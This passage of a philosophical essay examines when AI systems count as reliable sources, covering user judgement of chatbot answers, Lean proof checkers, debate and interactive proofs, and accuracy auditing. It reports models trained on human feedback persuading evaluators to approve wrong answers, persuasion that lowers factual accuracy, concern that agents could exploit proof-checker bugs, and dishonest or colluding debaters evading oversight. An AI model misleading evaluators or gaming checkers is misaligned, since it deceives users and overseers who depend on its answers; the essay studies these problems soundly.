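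A reliabilist can use Herbert's argument without the premise about norms. If tests show that a chatbot is right about common drugs 97% of the time, and 90% is enough, then a user who believes all its answers about them is reliable. It makes no difference whether the chatbot's accuracy comes from a social norm or from good training data. But the conclusion covers only the kind of question tested, and users don't choose their questions the way testers do.

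### Questions that users cannot answer themselves

People tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Questions that are hard for users may also be harder for the chatbot, which would lower *b*. When users most need an informant, they also have fewer beliefs of their own to compare the answers with, so Goldberg's unconscious comparison works less well and *a* and *f* move closer together.

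Suppose a user asks 100 questions. She could have answered 20 of them herself, and the chatbot is right on 96% of these. She accepts 98% of its true answers and 20% of its false ones. On the other 80 questions the chatbot is right 85% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its answers whether they are true or false. Overall, the chatbot is right 87.2% of the time, and 88% of the beliefs she forms are true. Her checking adds less than one percentage point, even though she judges the first 20 answers well, because nearly all the errors are among the answers she cannot judge.

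This user might well think she is good at spotting the chatbot's mistakes, because she notices most of its errors on familiar subjects and nobody tells her about the ones she misses.

### How well people judge AI answers

Lie-detection experiments are poor evidence about chatbots because they mostly test whether people can read a speaker's behaviour. More direct evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), in which 301 people saw questions with a language model's answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, which people without special training answer little better than chance. Others were short-answer trivia questions. The models were right on 50%, 55% and 63% of the questions chosen for them.

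Participants overestimated how often the models were right. The models' internal probabilities were also a better guide to which answers were right than participants' judgements were. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Participants' judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to sound unsure wherever the model's internal probability was low. The models' usual wording had therefore left out information that would have helped participants.

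The study's design may partly explain the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' internal confidence fairly evenly, so there were more doubtful answers than in a random sample. People used to more accurate answers would naturally guess too high. The design does not so easily explain why people had difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for the formula. The models are also old. Newer ones make fewer errors, which raises *b*, but that doesn't mean people have become better at spotting the errors that remain.

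Two experiments suggest that the difficulty persists. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. In the formula, trust raised both *a* and *f*. Greater scepticism would lower both, so neither attitude replaces the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Psychologists therefore measure sensitivity, which is how well people distinguish true from false, separately from their general readiness to accept. A quiz experiment listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) did this by mixing a chatbot's invented answers with correct ones.

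In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. Their judgements were generally less accurate for those three than for the two without errors. The lie-detection observers showed the same pattern, since people who lean towards acceptance judge accurately when there is no error or lie to find.

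### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could make errors harder to spot. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its true answers and 30% of its false ones. They then approve 72% of its answers overall. Training could raise this to 78% by making the model right 80% of the time, or, with no gain in accuracy, by making its false answers so convincing that raters approve half of them. The share of approved answers that are true would rise from 87.5% to 92% in the first case and fall to 81% in the second.

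In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that, after training on human feedback, their models convinced evaluators more often without doing the tasks better, and the evaluators approved more wrong answers. The models are now old, and the evaluators worked under time limits.

Training can also reward persuasion directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. In one test, a program generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved people's opinions 2.32 percentage points further and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful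 conversations made their claims more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

Instructions had a larger effect than this selection of replies. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An instruction that the user may never see can therefore lower *b* by 16 points for the same model on the same topics.

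### Why persuasiveness is a poor indicator of truth

People may think they can judge an answer by how convincing it is. They would then be using persuasiveness as what Craig calls an indicator property, which has to correlate with being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides strong evidence that persuasiveness does not. The study included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The AI systems changed opinions on British policy questions more than any group of people in the study did, and by 4.6 percentage points more than a group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

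The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

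Listeners mostly failed to notice which claims were false. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned a lot equally often with either. They might have done better if asked to check, but they were discussing a policy and, like most chatbot users, were not looking for errors.

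If true and false claims are equally convincing, a listener who judges claims by how convincing they are will accept both at the same rate (*a* = *f*). Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a user finds three-quarters of its true answers and three-quarters of its false ones convincing. Then 80% of the answers she believes are true, the same share as if she had believed them all.

Choosing between sources in this way can be worse than choosing at random. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions by 3.5 percentage points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. A user who tried both versions and kept the more convincing one would have chosen the less accurate source. The newer version's false claims do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to use invented information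 did not significantly increase that model's persuasiveness.

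## Reliability detectable by some possible means

Under the detectability-in-principle account, an AI system is a reliable source if a high enough share of its answers are true and some possible evaluator could show this by some possible means.

To show that a source is reliable, a means must do more than lead someone to believe it. It must be one that would usually give a different result for a source that is not reliable enough. Suppose a tester tosses a coin and declares a chatbot accurate if the coin lands heads. She may be right, but she was just as likely to approve an inaccurate chatbot. Checking a chatbot's answers against pharmacology references would meet this condition, since a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would score well and one that is right 60% of the time would not.

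It is harder to say what "possible" means.

### Four levels of possibility

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if it also breaks no law of nature. Travelling faster than light is logically but not physically possible. A computation is feasible if people could realistically provide the time and machinery it needs. The narrowest sense of possibility covers only what someone can do with existing equipment and methods.

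Imagine an AI system that examines circuit designs. Each circuit has some on-off switches and an alarm, and the system answers whether any setting of the switches would trigger the alarm. It is right 97% of the time, whatever the size of the circuit. To test it on circuits of a given size, an engineer picks 500 of them and tries every setting of each. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 30 switches have about a billion and 70 have about a billion trillion. Suppose one computer tries a billion settings a second, and the largest facility people could build, which nobody has built yet, would hold ten million of these computers.

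| Switches per circuit | Time to test 500 circuits | Narrowest level at which the test is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 minutes on one computer | Today's means |
| 70 | Just under 2 years in the facility | Feasible computation |
| 90 | About 2 million years in the facility | Physics |
| 1,000 | Too long for any computer made from the matter in the observable universe | Logic |

The system is equally accurate in every row. If "possible" means logically possible, the system is a reliable source about all these circuits. If it means physically possible, the system is not a reliable source about circuits with 1,000 switches. If it means possible with feasible computation, the system is a reliable source only about circuits with up to 70 switches, or up to 30 if it means possible with today's means.

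These verdicts depend on the assumption that the only test is to try every setting, and a cleverer method could change them. Some answers are much easier to check than others. If the system answers that the alarm can go off, it can name a setting that triggers it, and the engineer can try that setting. The engineer needs a full search only if the system answers that no setting triggers the alarm. So what people can detect depends partly on what a system supplies with its answer.

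### The dilemma about unrestricted means

If the possible means include direct knowledge of every fact, an all-knowing observer could check each answer against the truth. Any source whose answers are mostly true would pass, so requiring detectability would add nothing to requiring reliability. The only exceptions are claims such as "The number of coins in that jar is even, and nobody will ever know it", which may be true but which nobody could confirm, because knowing it would make it false.

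If the means are narrower than that, the condition excludes some accurate sources, and its defenders need a reason for excluding them. The natural reason is that nobody can use reliability that nobody can detect, since Craig's inquirer wanted detectability in order to choose an informant. But the woman who asked about ibuprofen cannot use reliability that only a clinical trial would reveal. If the condition is based on usefulness to the inquirer, it should count only the means she has, and the account becomes the same as detectability here and now. Its defenders need a reason for excluding some accurate sources that does not also limit the means to the inquirer's own.

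Those who require that reliability be detectable by some possible means might exclude only direct knowledge of the answers and insist on evidence or instruments. If any logically possible instrument counts, this changes almost nothing. A camera that photographs the distant past involves no contradiction, and it would show what the weather was like on an afternoon 40,000 years ago. Excluding all prior knowledge of the answers would rule out too much, because ordinary testers compare a system's answers with some that they already know.

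A limit set by physics has a better rationale, because detection is a physical process and a difference that no one could ever physically detect cannot matter to any inquirer. Yet this limit excludes few sources. For a system to be right about that afternoon's weather by more than luck, something must connect its answers to the weather, and an investigator might use the same connection. She could still fail to detect the system's reliability if she had no other evidence, because she would be repeating its answers without checking them. The resulting account therefore differs only slightly from plain reliabilism.

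Limiting the means to feasible computation excludes sources that people might want, such as the system's answers about circuits with 90 switches. Some hidden faults provably escape all feasible testing, so a sound system can fail the condition when testing is the only way to tell it from a faulty one. The reason for the limit is that no patient, hospital or government could act on reliability that no realistic effort could detect. The means need not be the woman's own, because a health ministry can pay for a trial and publish the result for her. The limit extends Craig's objectivisation from actual people to possible people. The limit is vague, however, since a test that takes 2 years seems feasible, one that takes 2 million does not, and nothing marks the exact boundary. Computer scientists define feasibility more sharply, by requiring that the number of steps grow no faster than a fixed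 power of the problem's size. But that definition applies to whole families of problems, and does not settle whether anyone could carry out a particular test.

Counting only today's means sets the clearest limit but has an awkward result. The system would become a reliable source about circuits with 70 switches on the day somebody finished the ten-million-computer facility, even though the system itself had not changed. This may not bother a regulator who has to decide on present evidence, but it should bother someone who thinks of reliability as a property of the system itself.

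Feasible computation therefore seems the best of these limits. It keeps the account distinct from plain reliabilism, and inquirers' needs give a reason for adopting it. But because the reason comes from those needs, a defender can claim only that reliability doesn't depend on which evaluator is asking, not that it has nothing to do with evaluators.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can already detect with great confidence that some AI outputs are correct. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and described 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

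Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing out a theorem and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, reports that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised to add more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the manuscripts, quotes OpenAI's warning about the rest, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

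Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. None of the three had Lean code. A human reader can easily overlook a sign error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step.

Even today's means of detecting reliability are not available to everyone. Anthropic generated a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the writer of the Xena blog to look at it. The writer's computer ran out of memory, so the writer declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

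### A correct output and a reliable source

A kernel's approval of a proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how often the model that wrote the proof is right. An unreliable model and a kernel can together be a very reliable source. Suppose the model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are correct, and the kernel accepts 290 of the correct ones and none of the others. A mathematician who believes only the accepted proofs gains 290 true beliefs and no false ones, even though only 30% of the model's proofs are correct.

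OpenAI's figures don't show how reliable the model is either. The model produced results worth posting on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, but this doesn't measure how often its manuscripts are right. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but they reflect only the errors found within a day. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

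The manuscripts with complete Lean proofs aren't representative of the rest, because Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs. They would all be correct even if every other manuscript were wrong. To estimate the model's reliability, someone would have to pick manuscripts at random and determine whether each is correct, including those that nobody has managed to formalise.

### The checker and the statement

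Once a kernel has accepted a proof, a reader no longer has to trust the model. She still relies on the kernel and on the formal statement matching the paper's informal claim.

Xena illustrates the problem of meaning with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. In Lean, the obvious symbol for positive whole numbers also includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a statement that uses the symbol carelessly is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though no proof of it could pass the kernel. A more dangerous mistake is one that makes the statement true but empty. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both more than 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a proof of the statement.

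A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper does. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. The main result of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the paper's code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could think the main result had been formally checked.

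The match is much harder to check for some theorems than for others. Leech and colleagues describe a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a kind of algebraic structure. Xena finds that the formal statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false. In November, mathematicians had not yet compared statements systematically across OpenAI's release, though Xena saw no reason to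 expect failures.

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent try this without being asked, but a short spike of bug discoveries led Lean's developers to add more kernels.

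One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, which in effect means it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, although people wanted con-leche partly because they doubted that kernel. This circularity is less worrying than it looks, because the kernel would wrongly accept this proof only if the proof triggered a bug in it, and people can also check the proof with other kernels. The proof assumes that a standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against bugs in that software, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another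 programming language, whose supporting software is unlikely to have the same bug.

Using several kernels helps only to the extent that their faults are independent. If two kernels would each miss a certain kind of false proof one time in 1,000, independently, both would miss it one time in a million. If they share the fault, both would miss it one time in 1,000, the same rate as with one kernel.

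### How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

Most claims have no formal proof. Interactive proofs and debate let a judge check some answers she could not work out herself.

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover she doesn't trust. For example, a man tells a colour-blind woman that one of two balls is red and the other green, though they look identical to her. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always answer correctly if the balls differ in colour, but if they don't, he has to guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. By repeating the test, she can detect that he sees a difference between the balls that she can't see.

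Such a procedure has two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness means that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Soundness is harder to ensure when the prover is a language model, because the model's answers may influence what the verifier asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore has the verifier decide whether to accept a claim using only checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false one, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation.

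Debate adds a second powerful system with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. Suppose system A states the total of a million numbers and the judge has time for only a few sums. A gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the stated total. System B then points to the half it considers wrong, and A divides that half in the same way. After 20 rounds of this, one number is left, and the judge looks it up. If the total was wrong, at every stage the subtotals fail to add up or at least one of them is wrong, so an honest B can follow the error down to a single number. If the total was right and A is honest, B has no error to find. The judge does 20 additions instead of a million, but the method fails if A and B collude.

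Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in theory, a limited judge can settle much harder problems by judging a debate than she could alone. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version in which a cross-examiner follows another system's claims about each step of a computation and may challenge one. The judge rules only on the disputed step, so she can oversee computations that she could not feasibly perform. Debate can thus make it feasible to detect whether an answer is correct, even though the judge is no more capable than before.

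### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

B can find the wrong half of a list by adding it up. In other subjects, a dishonest debater may split a false conclusion into so many plausible claims that an honest opponent knows one of them must be false but cannot tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy in which the opponent, called the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each claim. The other debater then has to argue that a particular estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

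If a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims and the estimator gives each a 97% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5%. The estimator can therefore consistently doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. But if each estimate were 99.9%, the chance would be about 90%. An argument this sensitive to small changes is unstable, and the method may fail to establish its conclusion even when the conclusion is true. An honest estimator can still defeat any incorrect argument, so instability keeps the judge from accepting some true conclusions but does not lead her to accept false ones.

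The 2025 method guarantees good results only on average, and that average depends on which questions people ask, just as the novice's depended on the mix of images. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method with a guarantee for every problem in the same stable class, so the guarantee holds for any selection of problems from that class.

These theorems protect a judge against dishonest debaters but not against her own errors, and better methods will not remove this limitation. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate model the task as a computation that occasionally uses a human judgement, which they treat as correct by definition. If the judge wrongly believes that a certain dose is safe, an honest debate may lead her to a false conclusion that follows from her mistake.

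### Debate in practice

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal 2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic as strong as the proposer also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

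The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. The judges' scores, which combined how well they recognised right and wrong solutions, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was hardly better, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic, whose opinion it summarised as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the formula for monitoring, since a critic adds nothing unless it helps the judge tell true answers from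 false ones.

Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and that further rounds added no measurable benefit. In the example of summing a million numbers, by contrast, the judge needs every round to locate the error. Theorems about long debates may therefore do little to explain why present models benefit from a critic.

Interactive proofs have a similar weakness when a language model acts as the verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that such a verifier may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones when questions are near the limit of its competence. The paper's strong results on a test of graduate-level science came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier was competent enough to keep challenging the prover.

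### Checking a rate instead of an answer

Debate usually settles one answer at a time, but *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can check a model's overall accuracy with help from an owner she doesn't trust.

Suppose the owner claims that a model is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. The auditor draws 2,500 fresh questions, and the owner grades the model's answers to all of them. About 2,375 are correct, so to report 97% the owner has to pass off about 50 wrong answers as right. If the auditor regrades 150 answers chosen at random, or 6% of the total, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of these and so detecting the false claim about the model's reliability.

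The owner's help reduces the grading she has to do, but she still has to collect all the questions. To catch overstatements half as large, she needs about twice as much grading but four times as many questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of interaction can reduce the number of questions needed when they must come from real use rather than from a program that generates them.

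The auditor also needs some way to tell whether an answer is right. Honest human graders may disagree, and the method has to allow for twice their average disagreement. If the auditor wants to catch an overstatement of 2 percentage points and the graders differ by 1 point on average, the allowance takes up the full 2 points and the method guarantees nothing. This matters on subjects where experts disagree about the truth, though perhaps not for arithmetic.

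### Testing a system against its own answers

All these tests need some access to the truth that does not come from the system being tested. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes the circularity that arises without it. Suppose engineers build an AI system to pick out misinformation. To know that the posts it picks out are false, they have to know that its method is reliable, but to know that, they have to know that the posts are false.

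Jonathan Vogel's well-known example shows why this is a special difficulty for reliabilists. A driver never checks her fuel gauge against anything else. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After a hundred such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is in fact reliable, process reliabilism seems to imply that each of her beliefs about the tank is justified, and so perhaps that her conclusion about the gauge is justified too. Yet she has learned nothing about whether the gauge works, because a broken one would have produced the same perfect record. Her method fails the requirement that a test would usually give a different result for an unreliable source.

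AI developers can do the same thing without noticing. If they use a chatbot to write the answer key for its own test, it will score close to 100% however many of its answers are false. Using a second chatbot to write the key only partly solves the problem. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of the questions, since both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question, and the first chatbot scores 100% even though 20% of its answers are wrong.

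Selecting the questions can have a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot is right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and testers keep only the 600 on which it gives the same answer every time, of which 570 are right. The resulting 95% accuracy applies to a user who also asks several times and ignores inconsistent answers, but the chatbot is right only 80% of the time for a user who asks once and believes the reply.

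Engineers can check a system's answers against expert consensus, but *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that experts agree most firmly on easy questions, such as whether the Sun is a star. A system that gets these right may do much worse on questions that still divide the experts. The paper recommends letting many people and institutions contest each other's claims in public. Their disagreement makes it harder for one process to supply both the answers and the evidence that they are right, though, like expert consensus, it does not give anyone direct access to the truth.

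We can check an AI system's reliability without circularity when some of the answers we check it against come from an independent source. A proof checker provides such answers in formal mathematics, and we can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. Whether patients in a 20-year drug trial develop kidney disease, for example, doesn't depend on what the system predicted about them.

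## Measuring accuracy: which questions count, and rare serious errors

A tester with a perfect answer key still has to decide which questions to ask. Consider again the chatbot that is right 95% of the time about common drugs but only 60% about rare ones. It scores 91.5% on a test where nine in ten questions are about common drugs, but 77.5% on a test where only half are. If the pass mark is 90%, it passes the first test and fails the second, even though both testers graded every answer correctly.

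### The generality problem

Reliabilists face the same difficulty in their definition of justification. The process that produced the woman's belief about ibuprofen belongs to several types, each with a different ratio of true to false beliefs, so the theory doesn't determine whether her belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

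*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) reviews several proposed solutions. Comesaña identifies the type by the evidence for the belief, which in a simple case is just that the AI system gave this answer. Olsson and Jönsson go by how people ordinarily describe the process, and most people would say that the user believed the answer because the AI said so. For Lyons, two beliefs share a type if the believer's mind went through the same steps with the same settings. All three put every belief that a trusting user forms from a system's answers into one broad type, because she handles every answer the same way.

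Beebe's solution gives much narrower types. He keeps dividing a type until no factor affects how often its beliefs are true. Dutant and Olsson object that this division stops only when the beliefs in each type are all true or all false. For example, if someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, the answer is right only for 2 × 2, so "adding to find 2 × 2" becomes its own type, with 100% reliability. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, which would make the theory trivial.

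### Why the range has to be smaller than everything

Buijsman argues that even after the generality problem is solved and the process type is fixed, we still have to decide which instances of that type count toward the ratio. Most reliabilists seem to assume that all of them do. Buijsman calls the instances that count the "range of evaluation" and argues that it has to be smaller than the full set.

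In his main example, an image classifier gives a user the label "dog" for a picture she cannot see. The classifier correctly labelled more than 90% of the pictures its developers had set aside for testing. But those pictures are a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and classifiers usually have no label for nonsense. Small changes to an ordinary photograph can also cause errors. One classifier labelled a slightly altered photograph of a yellow bus as an ostrich.

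Image classifiers can also get realistic pictures wrong. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed a classifier pictures of vehicles in many different poses. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter perfectly in their usual positions. But it labelled the scooter a parachute when the researchers tilted it as if it were doing a wheelie, and it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. The classifier is now old, but the study shows that a system's accuracy on a test can be far from its accuracy over everything it might encounter.

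Accuracy can also change over time. Programs that predicted demand for products worked well until the pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more face masks and hand gel. An accuracy rate calculated over both periods would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

Buijsman concludes that nearly every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Yet people seem to gain justified beliefs from some of them, for instance when a system recognises ordinary traffic on a motorway. If that is right, reliability must be measured over a smaller range of inputs.

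A critic could reject the premise that these beliefs are justified. But human eyesight would also do badly if tested on every possible scene, including total darkness and thick fog, and few reliabilists would deny that eyesight gives us justified beliefs. A better objection is that Buijsman has only renamed the generality problem, because "believing this classifier, within range R" looks like a narrower type of process. He grants that one could describe it that way, but he doesn't, because the leading accounts of process types depend on what happens in the believer's mind, and nothing there changes when the bus turns over.

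It follows that the novice who believed every label was justified in believing the labels on familiar images, where the classifier was right 95% of the time. Schmidt and Blatt's account implies that the novice was not justified in believing those labels.

### Choosing the range

Neither an AI system's training data nor its designers' intentions are a good guide to which cases should count when measuring its accuracy. One could measure a system in normal circumstances, which Peter Graham defines, for a belief-forming process, as the circumstances in which it acquired its function. For an AI system, that would mean cases like its training data, but developers can overlook ordinary cases. Researchers found, for example, that a few strips of tape on a stop sign could make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Designers may also hope for too much from a system or, as with the language model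 GPT-3, expect too little.

Buijsman also considers the everyday sense of "normal" and rejects it because of a 2018 study of programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. All the faces were normal in this sense, but accuracy ranged from around 99% for white men to as low as 65.3% for the group with the worst results. If 80% of the photographs in a test showed white men and the rest showed people from that group, a program with these rates would score about 92% overall, which would understate its accuracy for white men and overstate it for the other group.

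Buijsman therefore proposes to restrict the range in two ways:

- By content: the range includes cases where the system gives a similar answer, and cases where a similar answer would have been correct.
- By input: the range includes only inputs sufficiently similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes such as a different nose but not a third eye.

The system's reliability within the range must also not be accidental. Suppose that most of the apparent barns in a district are stage sets, but the yellow ones happen to be real. A visitor who takes every yellow building there for a barn is always right, but only by luck. By contrast, a classifier that does well on the kind of picture its developers trained it on is not merely lucky. Buijsman leaves a full account of the difference for later work.

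The restriction by content makes sense, because image classifiers can be good at recognising teapots and bad at recognising printers. But including the cases a system missed can give a figure well below the share of its labels that are correct. Suppose a classifier labels 100 pictures "hammer", 95 of them correctly, and gives other labels to 60 pictures that do show a hammer. Buijsman's range contains all 160 pictures, and the classifier is right about 95 of them, or 59%. But if a user believes the classifier whenever it labels a picture "hammer", the user will be right 95% of the time. The missed hammers matter to someone who reads "spanner", but they don't seem to make the belief that a picture shows a hammer any less justified.

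The right size for the range of questions is also unsettled. If the range is too small, adding counts as a reliable way to work out 2 × 2, because 2 + 2 is also 4. If it is too large, nothing counts as reliable. Buijsman forbids choosing the range by looking at where the system succeeds. That rules out the worst abuses, but two honest auditors could still choose different ranges and reach different verdicts.

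### Whether a user can tell which range a question falls in

On Buijsman's view, the user's belief can be justified even if she doesn't know where the system's reliable range ends. An externalist can accept this, but it does not help her decide when to stop believing the system. In one experiment he cites, people used a program that predicted house prices and was less accurate on unfamiliar types of house. Those who didn't know how such programs work relied on it more for the unfamiliar houses.

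*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Among the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76% right) and best on visual ones (84%), while the models did best on the mathematical tasks (98%) and worst on the visual ones (83%). People and models did not answer exactly the same set of questions, so only the order is comparable. Still, a user who assumes that a chatbot will struggle where she would may be careful about the wrong answers.

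Similarity between questions is also a poor guide to whether models will answer them equally well. The questions come in groups of four that require the same skill and differ only in details such as names or layout. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18 models, accuracy was 28% on that variant and 97% on the other three, so the group average of 79% doesn't reflect accuracy on any of the four.

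This is a problem for Buijsman's proposal. To a person, the four variants are about as similar as questions can be, so any range that includes one should include the others. A measure of similarity based on how the models process questions might separate them, but no user could apply it. Narrowing the range to only the failed variant brings back the trivial result of Beebe's solution.

A model could help users spot its errors by signalling doubt. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not examine the correct answers in the same way, so these figures don't show whether doubt is a sign of error. If a model hedged just as often when it was right, its hedging would not help users tell which answers were wrong.

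None of this rules out detectability in principle, because an auditor with enough questions can find where the accuracy drops. It is a more serious problem for evaluator-relative reliability, because a user who cannot see where the accuracy drops is in the same position as the novice, whose share of true beliefs depended on the mix of images.

### Right once and right every time

The same answers can produce different scores depending on how accuracy is measured. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers from each model to each question. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries, four for each of the four variants in a group. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

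Small differences between models grow under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have produced 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

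Consistency therefore differs from the reliability that concerns a reliabilist. Imagine two models that are each right 95% of the time on 100 questions. One always fails the same five questions, while the other fails each question one time in 20. Someone who asks a question picked at random has the same chance of a true answer from both. Over four tries at each question, the first model is right every time on 95% of the questions and the second on only 81%. The first scores better on this measure, but repeating a question will never expose its mistakes. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in consistency to questions a model failed all six times and half to answers that varied from one try to the next.

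The right measure depends on what the system is for. The woman asked one question once, so the single-try rate is closer to what Goldman's ratio requires. A hospital that asks a system the same kind of question thousands of times may need the stricter measure.

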